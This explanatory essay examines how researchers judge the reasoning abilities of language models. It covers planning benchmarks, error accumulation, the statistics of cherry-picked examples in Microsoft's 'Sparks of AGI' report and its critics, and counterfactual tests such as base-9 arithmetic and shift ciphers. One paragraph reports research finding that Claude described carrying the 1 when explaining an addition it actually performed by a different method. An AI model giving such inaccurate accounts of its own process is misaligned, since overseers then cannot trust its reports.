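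Newport argued in 2024 that systems like GPT-4 would never be able to plan, however large they became, because they could not loop back or explore new possibilities. A commenter on his post replied that there is a loop, since each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. Newport thought planning this way would be very inefficient and expected developers to connect language models to separate planning programs instead.

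The commenter was right that it could work. Developers began to train models to write long chains of reasoning before answering, still one word at a time. Scores rose on Blocks World, a standard planning test in which the model lists the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. An article in Communications of the ACM reported that GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems in 2023. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported 62.6% for the best model without this training. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8%, but only 52.8% when the task was disguised by changing its vocabulary.

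Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including some with hundreds of blocks, and did not let the models use tools. For comparison, they ran specialised planning programs for up to 30 minutes per task. They also made a disguised version of each task by replacing every meaningful name with a random string.

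| System | Ordinary tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1, released two years after GPT-4 but without the long reasoning, solved only 20 tasks. GPT-5 solved so many more that Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement to training for reasoning. Gemini often identified familiar puzzles despite the disguise, so memory may have helped with some tasks. But in the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer disguised tasks than ordinary ones. Language models can now plan, although they use far more computing power than the specialised programs.

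Much of this ability depends on models writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff prevented models from reasoning in text before they answered. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, then correctly answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. The researchers conclude that most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. Bubeck had guessed in 2023 that next-word training might be fine but that a model would need something slightly different when it generates text. His guess was good, though the difference was smaller than he might have expected.

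There is also direct evidence that a model can plan a little without writing anything down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model had already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted the concept "green", it wrote one ending in "green". They had expected to show that the model didn't plan. It planned only one rhyme ahead, and it wasn't GPT-4, but the result shows that a model can plan even though it produces one word at a time.

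Bubeck's other complaint, that errors breed more errors, has held up well for models that answer directly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested it with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named words one after another and asked for the running total. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of no mistakes is about

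$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement in accuracy lets a model complete much longer tasks. In practice, accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the worse the model did later, and this happened with larger models too.

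Reasoning models did not have this problem, and they could do far more steps in one go. DeepSeek-V3 failed at two steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, managed 200 and GPT-5 more than 1,000. The models were told exactly what to do, so failures on this task were failures to carry out a plan. With the equation puzzle, researchers could not tell these apart from failures to make a plan.

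### A disputed proof

Corrêa and colleagues could count solved tasks because a program checked every plan. Sparks of AGI had no such check for most answers, so its researchers had to judge them by reading. This was difficult even for mathematical proofs. The report describes one of GPT-4's proofs as correct, but a reader in an online discussion of the report called a crucial step in it "complete nonsense".

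The proof concerned a function $g$ and a pair of numbers for which $g(x) + g(y) \le 2xy$. GPT-4 considered the case where $g(x) > x^2$ and asserted that $g(y)$ must then be less than $y^2$, since otherwise the inequality would fail. It didn't explain why, and it muddled its symbols along the way. Two other readers supplied the missing argument. A square is never negative, so $(x-y)^2 \ge 0$, which means that $x^2 + y^2 \ge 2xy$. If $g(y)$ were at least $y^2$, we would have

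$$g(x) + g(y) > x^2 + y^2 \ge 2xy$$

which contradicts the starting assumption. The first reader accepted this and changed the verdict from "incorrect" to "incomplete". But the reader still had doubts, because GPT-4 had left out the reasoning at the trickiest point, just as a student might do who knew where the proof had to go and not how to get there. Another reader, who thought the proof was valid, complained that near the end it used one letter for two different numbers.

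Everyone in this exchange could follow the mathematics and eventually agreed about it, but they disagreed about how much credit to give for a step that is true but unexplained. The first reader suggested asking models to "prove or provide a counterexample", and including a version of each problem with a small change that makes the statement false. This would expose a model that writes convincing proofs of any statement, true or false, and the grader wouldn't have to guess what lay behind a gap in a proof.

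Bubeck would ask GPT-4 to justify the step. A good reply would show that GPT-4 could fill the gap, but not that it had done so when it wrote the proof. Anthropic found that Claude's explanation of its arithmetic didn't match the method it had used. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two processes in parallel, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit, but when asked how it got 95, it described carrying the 1.

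## How strong is evidence made of chosen examples?

In *A test of artificial intelligence*, Eisenstein quotes Bubeck as calling GPT-4's repair of the unicorn with the missing horn "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems". Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, did not think the Microsoft team had produced any concrete evidence of intelligence. They disagreed about how much a drawing can prove, not about what GPT-4 drew.

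### What a single success can support

Someone could use the unicorn drawing to support any of three claims. The narrowest is that GPT-4 put the horn in the right place once. A broader one is that it would do so nearly every time it was asked. The broadest is that GPT-4 has a general ability to reason about shapes and positions, which it would also use on maps, floor plans and drawings of other animals.

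A chosen example is an existence proof, which directly shows only that a system can do something at least once. Supporting a claim about reliability requires repeating the task and counting the failures. Supporting a claim about a general ability requires varying the task and ruling out other ways of getting the right answer, as later researchers tried to do in controlled studies.

A pocket calculator does arithmetic reliably but can do almost nothing else. It is harder to judge a system that does many things unreliably. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Eisenstein that if a model does the right thing 80% of the time and "something bizarre" the other 20%, she isn't sure she would call that knowing or understanding. People make mistakes too, but theirs are easier to predict, since someone who gets 80% on a maths test has usually missed the harder questions. GPT-4's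 abilities were so uneven that its successes were a poor guide to where it would fail.

Sparks of AGI relies on larger claims than existence proofs can establish on their own, however many the paper contains. Its statement that GPT-4's performance was close to human level describes what the model usually does, and "general intelligence" is a claim about ability.

### The arithmetic of picking the best answer

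Language models usually choose each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can get a good answer on one try and a bad answer on the next. Suppose a model solves a certain task 30% of the time. If someone tries it five times, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

because the chance that all five tries fail is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. A researcher who keeps the best of five answers will therefore usually have a success to show, even though the model fails more often than not.

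A reader can judge how impressive the published success is by estimating how much more likely a much better model, one that solves the task 90% of the time, would be than this model to produce the same result.

| What the researcher reports | Chance with the 30% model | Chance with the 90% model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A success on the only try | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| At least one success in five tries | 83% | almost 100% | 1.2 |
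| Five successes in five tries | 0.24% | 59% | 243 |

A success on a single try favours the better model by three to one. If the researcher picked the best of five tries, the ratio drops to 1.2 to one, which is almost no evidence. Running five tries took more work than running one, and the researcher could have had much better evidence by publishing all five answers.

Even a perfect record leaves a lot of room for failure when it is short. If a model fails at a rate $f$, the chance of ten successes in ten independent tries is $(1-f)^{10}$. This falls to 5% when

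$$f = 1-0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes 29 successes in a row to bring that limit below 10%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. A failure rate of one in four hardly matters when a model writes poems, but it does when the model gives medical advice.

These figures also assume that the tries are a fair sample of some set of tasks. If a model has memorised an answer, ten correct repetitions of it are little more evidence than one. And if an examiner thinks up ten different tasks, the 26% limit applies to the tasks that this examiner would think up, which may not resemble the ones a doctor or a lawyer would bring. Nobody has a list of all the tasks in "mathematics" or "psychology" to sample from at random.

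Researchers can choose which tasks to report as well as which answers. If a model can do one in five of the tasks a team invents, and the team invents a hundred, the team will have about twenty successes, enough for a long and impressive paper.

The Microsoft team published many of GPT-4's failures along with its successes, and Bubeck noted that the model couldn't solve a Sudoku puzzle. But readers can't infer a success rate from these examples without knowing how each was chosen. A small unselected sample would have been more useful. If a model does something bizarre 20% of the time, as in Pavlick's hypothetical, ten unselected answers have an 89% chance of including at least one bizarre one.

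### Rewording, grading and judging what is new

In open-ended probing, it isn't always clear what counts as an attempt. Suppose a researcher asks a question and gets a bad answer, rewords the question and gets another bad answer, then rewords it again and gets a good one. The researcher may believe that the first two wordings were unclear and count this as one success in one try, while someone else would count one in three.

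Rewording a question is a good way to find out what a model can do at its best. The step-by-step prompt for arithmetic was a useful example because "Sparks of AGI" gave the exact wording and the range of numbers it worked for. But when readers see only the version that worked, they can't tell how many others were tried or how much the examiner contributed. Anyone who rewords a question after seeing a wrong answer knows what went wrong, and may put a hint into the new wording without meaning to.

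Follow-up questions have a similar problem. An examiner may naturally press a model after a poor answer and stop after a good one, which gives the model more chances to correct a mistake than to make one after a success. To its credit, Bubeck's team sometimes did the opposite with the unicorn and followed a good answer with a harder question.

In most cases, the researchers who set the task also judged the answers, and they knew which result would support their case. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, warn about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs or to interpret evidence as supporting them. They cite an experiment by Kloft and colleagues in which people did better at a task when they wrongly believed that an AI was helping them, even when the researchers had described the AI in negative terms. This suggests that expectations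 about AI are hard to set aside, but the experiment measured how well people did the task, not how generously they would grade an AI's answers. The Microsoft researchers' early scepticism is some protection against bias, but they had changed their minds by the time they wrote the report.

The hardest judgement was whether a task was new. Bubeck was confident that GPT-4 had not copied its unicorn partly because of further experiments, which he mentioned to Microsoft Research but did not describe. Samuel Bowman, an AI researcher at New York University, told Eisenstein that testers have to be "super-creative" and invent tests unlike anything on the internet, and that even then they should treat the results with caution. This seems right, because no one can check a test against everything on the internet. Testers can also easily miss a near match because, as Mitchell points out, models can pick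 up statistical associations that are far too subtle for people to notice.

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) describes two cases in which models could answer correctly for the wrong reasons. In the first, programs trained to recognise skin cancer in photographs showed promising results, but other researchers found that they were relying on rulers and surgical ink marks, which appeared in the pictures of cancer. In the second, models answered multiple-choice questions about images and scored 65.7%, where random guessing would give 25%. When researchers gave them only the answer options, without the image or the question, they still scored 52.9%. Nobody would have discovered this by reading through the correct answers one by one.

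These shortcuts depended on regularities in large, fixed datasets, and a new drawing task probably has fewer regularities to exploit. In this respect Bubeck's method was better than the benchmarks he criticised. But it didn't include the test that had exposed the shortcuts, which was to remove information a model should need and see whether it still succeeded.

Another check is to run the same test on a system that nobody considers intelligent. Altmeyer and colleagues did this for a different kind of evidence, the patterns inside a model. Gurnee and Tegmark had shown in 2023 that a simple statistical method could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's internal activity as it processed their names, and some people concluded that the model had learned a map of the world. Altmeyer and colleagues took the same data on places, blurred the coordinates with random noise,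 added many irrelevant features, and fed it all into a small, untrained neural network. The same statistical method recovered rough coordinates from that network.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, since their network received blurred coordinates as input and the language model received only names. But an untrained network knows nothing about geography, so reading coordinates out of a system doesn't by itself show that it understands where places are. The Microsoft team also compared GPT-4 with ChatGPT on some tasks. When ChatGPT failed a task, such as stacking the eggs, GPT-4's success is evidence of a real difference between the two. When the team tried a task only on GPT-4, readers have to guess how surprising the result is.

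### Four objections from outside Microsoft

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, accepted the report's examples but not its conclusions, saying that it "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims" (Siebel School, *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023). Ringer worried that praising a system's intelligence encourages people to trust it even when it is deeply flawed.

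A likely misuse of an existence proof is to treat it as evidence of reliability. A reader learns that GPT-4 wrote a program to estimate the risk of diabetes, concludes that it can be relied on for similar programs, and doesn't check the next one. Bubeck warned against this on a Microsoft Research podcast, saying that GPT-4 "cannot be used for critical missions yet", but far more people saw the report's title than heard the podcast.

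Sap complained that companies were using research papers as publicity. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to the Khaleej Times, so it stood to gain if people believed that GPT-4 was a breakthrough. That doesn't make GPT-4's unicorn drawing any worse, but it matters when the evidence is made of chosen examples, because readers depend on the judgement of the people choosing. With a benchmark, the questions and marking are fixed in advance and anyone can see if a company has left some questions out, so readers have less reason to care what the company stands to gain.

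Kodner and colleagues compare companies that report on their own models to a used-car salesman describing a car. Used-car buyers in the United States can order an independent history of the car, but nothing similar exists for language models. Altmeyer and colleagues draw on the scientific norms that the sociologist Robert Merton set out in 1942. These include sharing findings openly, not acting out of self-interest, and suspending judgement until detached people have examined a claim. A company that tests its partner's secret product and announces the result will find it hard to meet any of these norms, even if its researchers are honest.

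Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, offers a more usable standard. She defines AI hype as claims without empirical or rigorous theoretical support, and cites Sparks of AGI as an example of researchers claiming reasoning abilities for language models. For her, a claim has empirical support if it comes from properly designed, reproducible research, holds outside the original experiment, and is worded precisely. For instance, a researcher should report that a model got a high score on a multiple-choice test, not that it understands language. The precise wording for the unicorn would be that GPT-4 put a horn back on a drawing after researchers had altered the code, which is much easier to defend than a claim of "undeniable evidence" of reasoning.

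Marcus thought the secrecy was worse than the exaggeration. He compared Microsoft and OpenAI to a crank who claims credit for a great idea but refuses to explain how it works and shows only its output. He thought most scientists would stop reading such a person's work. Because the companies had disclosed neither GPT-4's design nor its training data, he concluded that nobody could seriously test the claim that it had a form of general intelligence.

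The comparison with a crank is a bit unfair, since millions of people could soon use a version of GPT-4 and see that it was remarkable. Marcus also goes too far in saying that the claim is untestable without the training data, since researchers can change a familiar task so that a memorised answer is wrong. But his objection counts against the claim that the tasks were novel. Only OpenAI could have searched the training data to settle whether the TikZ unicorn was new.

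Alison Gopnik, a professor of psychology at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the Khaleej Times story, "When we see a complicated system or machine, we anthropomorphize it", and added that people who work in the field do it too. She thought GPT-4 was clearly powerful but found it unclear whether its text came from anything like human reasoning or common sense. She also disliked constant comparisons between AI and people, as if they were competing on a game show.

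People have long attributed human qualities to machines. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and replying with open-ended questions. Some users talked to it as though it were a person. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He said that if he hadn't known what it was, he would have thought it was a seven- or eight-year-old who happened to know physics. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, told Eisenstein that this tendency is particularly strong with machines that imitate human communication. Bareis (2026) argues in *Ask Me Anything* that the chat format encourages it, because exchanging questions and answers feels like playing with a companion.

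Bubeck called this danger a big one in the same interview in which he described asking GPT-4 for marital advice. Gopnik's objection is stronger against some of Bubeck's examples than others. Whether GPT-4 put the unicorn's horn on its head doesn't depend on how anyone feels about GPT-4. But the only evidence that the marital advice was good is that Bubeck found it thoughtful, and people found ELIZA thoughtful too. Bubeck regarded interaction as the essence of intelligence, but people judge machines least reliably in conversation.

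### Tests that nobody could repeat

Mitchell's main complaint was that the experiments "are not reproducible". She said it was unclear exactly which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. Outsiders had only the weaker public model, so that model's failures couldn't refute the report.

A success on the public model was ambiguous too. The report was online from March 2023, and its unicorn and egg tasks were widely discussed, so later versions of the model may have trained on those discussions. Marcus relayed a related warning from the computer scientist Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data. Outsiders who tried the report's tasks may therefore have made them less useful for testing later versions.

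The public model also changed. Eisenstein reports that some researchers found large differences in performance between successive versions of GPT-4. Kodner and colleagues note that companies keep changing their models as people find new failures. This helps customers, but it makes published failures as hard to check as published successes. If a critic posts a mistake and the model answers correctly a month later, the model may have improved in general, or the company may have fixed only that mistake.

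Marcus called these corporate practices "a disaster for science". Pavlick described how some researchers partly work around them by building small models with the same type of architecture as GPT-4 and leaving out of the training data anything that would give away the answers to a test. This way, they know for certain that a task is new to the model. But a small model may be unable to do the things that made GPT-4 interesting, so the results can show how an ability might work but not whether GPT-4 had it.

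### What the defence gets right

Some of this criticism holds "Sparks of AGI" to a standard that it says it wasn't trying to meet, and there are good reasons to explore before measuring. In March 2023, hardly anyone knew what GPT-4 could do. A team that began with a careful experiment would have had to guess which ability was worth testing, and might have spent months measuring the wrong one.

The arithmetic work is a good example of exploration leading to measurement. Without the informal testing, the team would not have known to measure the effect of writing out the steps, which is one of the more convincing results in the report.

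Bubeck wanted controlled experiments to come next. He told Microsoft Research that studying GPT-4 was like trying to understand the phases of water by watching a waterfall flow in summer and freeze in winter, whereas physicists made progress by studying pure water in a laboratory. As an example, he described a Microsoft project called LEGO, in which researchers trained one neural network only on systems of linear equations and another on the equations plus Wikipedia. The first could solve systems with three variables, like those it had trained on, but failed with four or five. The second could also solve systems with four or five. Because the researchers knew what each network had trained on, they could tell what had made the difference.

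That was never possible with GPT-4. By Bubeck's own comparison, most of Sparks of AGI was staring at the waterfall. This is a reasonable way to start, and it may reveal things nobody has seen before, but the usual conclusion of such work is that something deserves a proper study. Sparks of AGI instead concluded that a technological leap had taken place and that GPT-4 could count as an early AGI.

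The report's examples are strongest against claims of impossibility. If someone says that no language model can ever do a certain thing, one success proves them wrong, even if the model failed a hundred times first. Bubeck and other members of the team had held views like this, so one good answer was a sufficient reason for them to change their minds.

How strongly a successful example counts against a claim depends on how precise the claim is. Many critics in 2023 thought of language models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase from an influential 2021 paper that described them as stitching together plausible language without understanding it. If this means that a model can only repeat text it has seen, the repaired unicorn is strong evidence against it. But if it means that a model lacks true understanding whatever it produces, no drawing could refute or confirm it.

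An existence proof is also more convincing when nobody has to judge the result. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that people didn't know how to prove, and that there would be "no ambiguity" if a system ever did. A correct new proof would avoid most of the problems with his own examples, because it couldn't have come from the training data and would be correct however many failed attempts came before it.

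### Do successes tell us more than failures?

Linguists have debated the same question in studying how children learn language. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, argue that a model's successes are more useful than its failures.

Suppose a linguist thinks that children can't learn a certain grammar rule unless they hear a particular kind of sentence. Researchers can't ethically keep such sentences from a child, but they can easily remove them from a model's training text. Warstadt and Bowman give the example of sentences with several nested clauses, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives." After removing all such sentences, a researcher tests whether the model detects the error when "lives" becomes "live". If it does, a learner can pick up the rule without hearing them. The result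 probably holds for children too, as long as the model had no other important advantage over them.

If the model fails, it is hard to know why. The sentences may be necessary, but the model has also never seen a girl or a house, or talked to anyone, and any of these could be the reason. In principle, a failure could be just as informative as a success, if the model had every advantage a child has and still couldn't learn the rule. Warstadt and Bowman prefer successes because it is much easier to take advantages away from a model than to give it everything a child has.

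Kodner and colleagues take the opposite side in a reply to the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. In a section titled "Failures are More Informative than Successes", they attack the view that a success proves that some neural network can do a task, whereas a failure might be due either to neural networks in general or to the current state of the technology. This view is broader than the one Warstadt and Bowman defend in their chapter.

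Their first reply is that success on a bad test proves nothing. Their example is BLiMP, a grammar test that Warstadt and Bowman helped create. One part is supposed to check whether a model can match a verb to its subject when the two are far apart, but Kodner and colleagues found that the subject is right next to the verb in two-thirds of these sentences. In the rest, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", the subject is always the first noun. A model could therefore get a perfect score by matching every verb to the first noun, which requires no knowledge of sentence structure.

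The other reply is that two systems can do the same thing in different ways. A digital clock and an analogue clock can look identical from the front, and someone who has opened only the digital one would be wrong to conclude that the other works the same way. So behaving like a person doesn't show that a model works like one, although behaving differently does show that this particular model, trained in this way, is not a good model of the human mind. Kodner and colleagues admit that such a failure doesn't rule out all neural networks.

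The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Warstadt and Bowman want to know what a learner with certain handicaps can do, and a success is better evidence of that. Kodner and colleagues want to know whether a model works the way people do. Since different processes can produce the same right answers, a failure can be better evidence for their question. For example, children learning English sometimes say "feeled" for "felt", which suggests they have learned a past-tense rule and are applying it too widely. They very rarely make the reverse mistake of saying "wang" for "winged". Neural networks don't reproduce this pattern of mistakes, even when they get more verbs right than earlier networks did.

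Both arguments apply to Sparks of AGI. The unicorn drawing fits Warstadt and Bowman's reasoning rather well, because the early GPT-4 had the disadvantage of never having processed an image. The drawing is therefore decent evidence that a system can learn from text alone roughly where the parts of an animal go. The same reasoning gives less support to comparisons with people, because language models have the advantage of reading far more. Warstadt and Bowman estimate that a ten-year-old has encountered about 100 million words, against about 200 billion for GPT-3, the model before ChatGPT.

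The test with backwards tools fits Kodner and colleagues' reasoning better, because GPT-4's failure showed its reliance on familiar patterns. A report containing only successes would have omitted that failure, and readers would have known less about how GPT-4 worked.

Chosen failures can mislead for the same reasons as chosen successes. *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, by Konstantine Arkoudas, called the model "utterly incapable of reasoning" on the basis of 21 problems. Even if he had drawn them at random and GPT-4 had failed every one, the results would still have been compatible with a success rate of up to 13% at 95% confidence. "Utterly incapable" also means that GPT-4 cannot reason at all, so a single genuine case of reasoning would refute it. Arkoudas and Bubeck both needed to establish whether any of GPT-4's right answers came from reasoning.

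## Do the abilities survive when the task is changed?

Researchers who can't see a model's training data can still look for reasoning by changing a familiar task so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, nearly all the sums on the internet are in base 10. A model that adds by a general procedure should also be able to add in base 9, where the steps are the same but each column carries at nine instead of ten. A model that has mostly learned what base-10 sums look like should do much worse.

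A counterfactual variant keeps the reasoning of a familiar task but changes a rule. In 2023, GPT-4 did worse on nearly all the variants researchers tried than on the original tasks, though rarely so badly that memory alone could explain its success on the originals. Later models have closed some of the gaps.

### Changing one rule

In base 10, 35 + 47 is 82. In base 9 the highest digit is 8, and 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over. The 3 goes in the last column and the 1 is carried, so the next column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 and the answer is 83. A model that answers 82 has added in base 10 instead of base 9.

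Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, treated every task as a function

$$f_w : X \to Y$$

that turns an input, such as two numbers, into an output, such as their sum, under a set of conditions $w$. For addition, $w$ includes the base. Someone who writes new sums in base 10 changes the input and leaves $w$ alone. Wu and colleagues changed $w$ and compared the model's accuracy under the old and new conditions. If the two versions are equally hard, the drop shows how much the model depends on the usual conditions.

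A model could also fail because it didn't understand the new rule. To test for this, Wu and colleagues gave each task a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. For example, 40 follows 38. If a model passes the check but fails the sums, it understood the rule but can't apply it reliably.

Testing arithmetic in base 9 avoids several of the problems with the Microsoft examples. A program can write a thousand sums and mark them, so nobody has to pick which answers to publish or decide how much credit to give. The ordinary base-10 version provides a baseline. The test works even though the model has surely read about base 9, because base 9 only needs to be much rarer than base 10 in the training data.

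### Eleven tasks for GPT-4

Wu and colleagues tested the public GPT-4 of March 2023, its predecessor GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. They ran most tasks both with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step." These are GPT-4's results with that instruction, except for writing programs, where they didn't use it.

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
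|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting a Python program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Writing Python programs | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 87% | 68% | – |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76% | 66–70% | 95–100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |
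| Placing objects from compass directions | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Drawing objects with code | Upside down | 86% | 51% | 99% |
| Fingering guitar chords | One or more strings retuned | 43% | 10–26% | 100% |
| Recalling a note in a melody | A different key | 64% | 45% | 94% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
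| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100% | 61% | 96% |

GPT-4 did worse on every changed task. It passed nearly all the checks of whether it had noticed the new rule, so failing to notice it explains little of the drop. Its 54% on the changed chess task was barely better than guessing, since half of the openings were legal. The drop in logic was fairly small, but the model may have been able to swap a changed word back, such as "headphones" for "dogs", and solve the familiar problem.

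GPT-4's accuracy in arithmetic depended more on how common a base is than on how close it is to 10. It scored 60% and 74% in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, but 39% and 57% in bases 9 and 11, which are the closest to 10. Longer numbers also lowered its accuracy much more in an unfamiliar base. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 39% to 15% in base 9.

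These results don't mean that GPT-4 could only recite. It got 39% of the base-9 sums right, while guessing would have got almost none. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score rose to 88%. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to a thousand other sums, so GPT-4 must either have learned something general from them or have known it already and needed a reminder. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained, since GPT-4 got 99.9% in base 10, and that extra examples helped less and less. That's true, but the 39% alone understates what GPT-4 could do. They also conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and they found that models that scored better on the usual tasks mostly did better on the changed ones too.

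The other models are harder to judge. In base 9, GPT-3.5 fell from 99% to 10% and Claude from 99% to 1%, but they passed only 77% and 48% of the comprehension checks, so they may have failed partly because they didn't understand the base. PaLM 2 was weaker than GPT-4 on most tasks, yet it scored 91% with the compass turned by 180 degrees, while GPT-4 scored 9%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may be familiar with different conditions because of their training data. Which conditions are usual therefore depends on the model, and outsiders have to guess them.

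Wu and colleagues didn't test people, though they expect people would cope with the changes given enough time. The original and changed versions of a task also aren't always equally hard. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician who knows a tune in one key may have to recall it in that key before transposing it. Such differences could explain a drop of several points, but hardly one of nearly sixty.

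### An upside-down unicorn

The drawing task comes closest to a controlled version of the Microsoft unicorn test. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code in Processing, a programming language for making pictures, that would draw an object upright, upside down, or rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. They forbade commands that rotate a finished picture. To check that GPT-4 understood the task, they also asked it to draw a line at the top of the canvas, whose position should change if the picture is rotated.

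Human judges accepted 86% of GPT-4's upright drawings, 51% of its upside-down ones, 47% of those rotated by 90 degrees, and 52% of those rotated by 180 degrees. For objects with a natural way up, such as a house, the judges required the right orientation, and GPT-4's score fell from 93% upright to 21% at 90 degrees. For objects with no natural way up, its score fell only from 76% to 70%. So at 90 degrees, GPT-4 could still draw objects about as well as it drew them upright, but it often didn't turn them.

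The published pictures show both kinds of failure. GPT-4 moved the line correctly but left the house and the penguin upright. It struggled to draw a recognisable unicorn or cake when it had to turn them.

Bubeck's team at Microsoft had also flipped a unicorn to face the other way before asking GPT-4 to replace its horn. That is a common pose, and the code they gave GPT-4 already included the position of the head. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to draw the whole animal in a position that hardly anyone draws. GPT-4 could evidently connect shapes to coordinates well enough to repair a drawing, but not well enough to produce a good one in an unusual orientation. The comparison isn't exact, because Bubeck's team had tested an earlier and reportedly more powerful version of the model.

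### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that language models, which spend most of their training predicting likely text, should favour likely text even on a task with only one right answer. They predicted that models would be more accurate when the task is common, when the right answer is likely text, and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely text.

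They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including counting, sorting, acronyms, Pig Latin, linear functions, reversing a list of words, and moving each "a", "an" or "the" in front of the word before it. The best known is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding the message means counting back the same number of places.

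One of their messages, with a shift of 12, begins "Iqxx, uf ime zaf". Counting back 12 places from I, wrapping from A to Z, gives W. The q becomes e and each x becomes l, so the first word is "Well". The whole message reads "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Its answer is fluent English and starts with the right letter, but "Wait" can't be correct because the coded word ends in a double letter.

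GPT-4 decoded the same sentence perfectly when the shift was 13, which is over 100 times more common in internet text because forums use it to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers. Ciphers are useful for this kind of test because a shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13, only rarer. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) points out that people's habits make some shifts more common, regardless of how many steps their size requires.

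In the most convincing result, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A lower score in base 9 than in base 10 could mean that base 9 is harder, but here the procedure is identical and only the message differs.

A little probability theory makes the result less mysterious. For any candidate answer,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

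A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a probability of zero in the first factor, so the right answer's likelihood as English makes no difference. An unsure decoder gives wrong answers some probability. Suppose the right answer fits the letters 100 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more likely as a sentence. The wrong answer is then ten times more probable overall. GPT-4 need not literally do this calculation, but its answer about the apocalypse is the kind of mistake you would expect if it did.

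Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 reversed 97% of word lists correctly when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% when it wasn't. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. The results confirmed their predictions about which conditions would make failure more likely. But they chose tasks on which they expected errors, so the figures don't measure how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use.

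A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated several of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. The model did far better than GPT-4, and most of the difference between common and rare tasks disappeared. On acronyms made from the first letter of each word it scored 100%, and on those made from the second letter it scored 99.9%.

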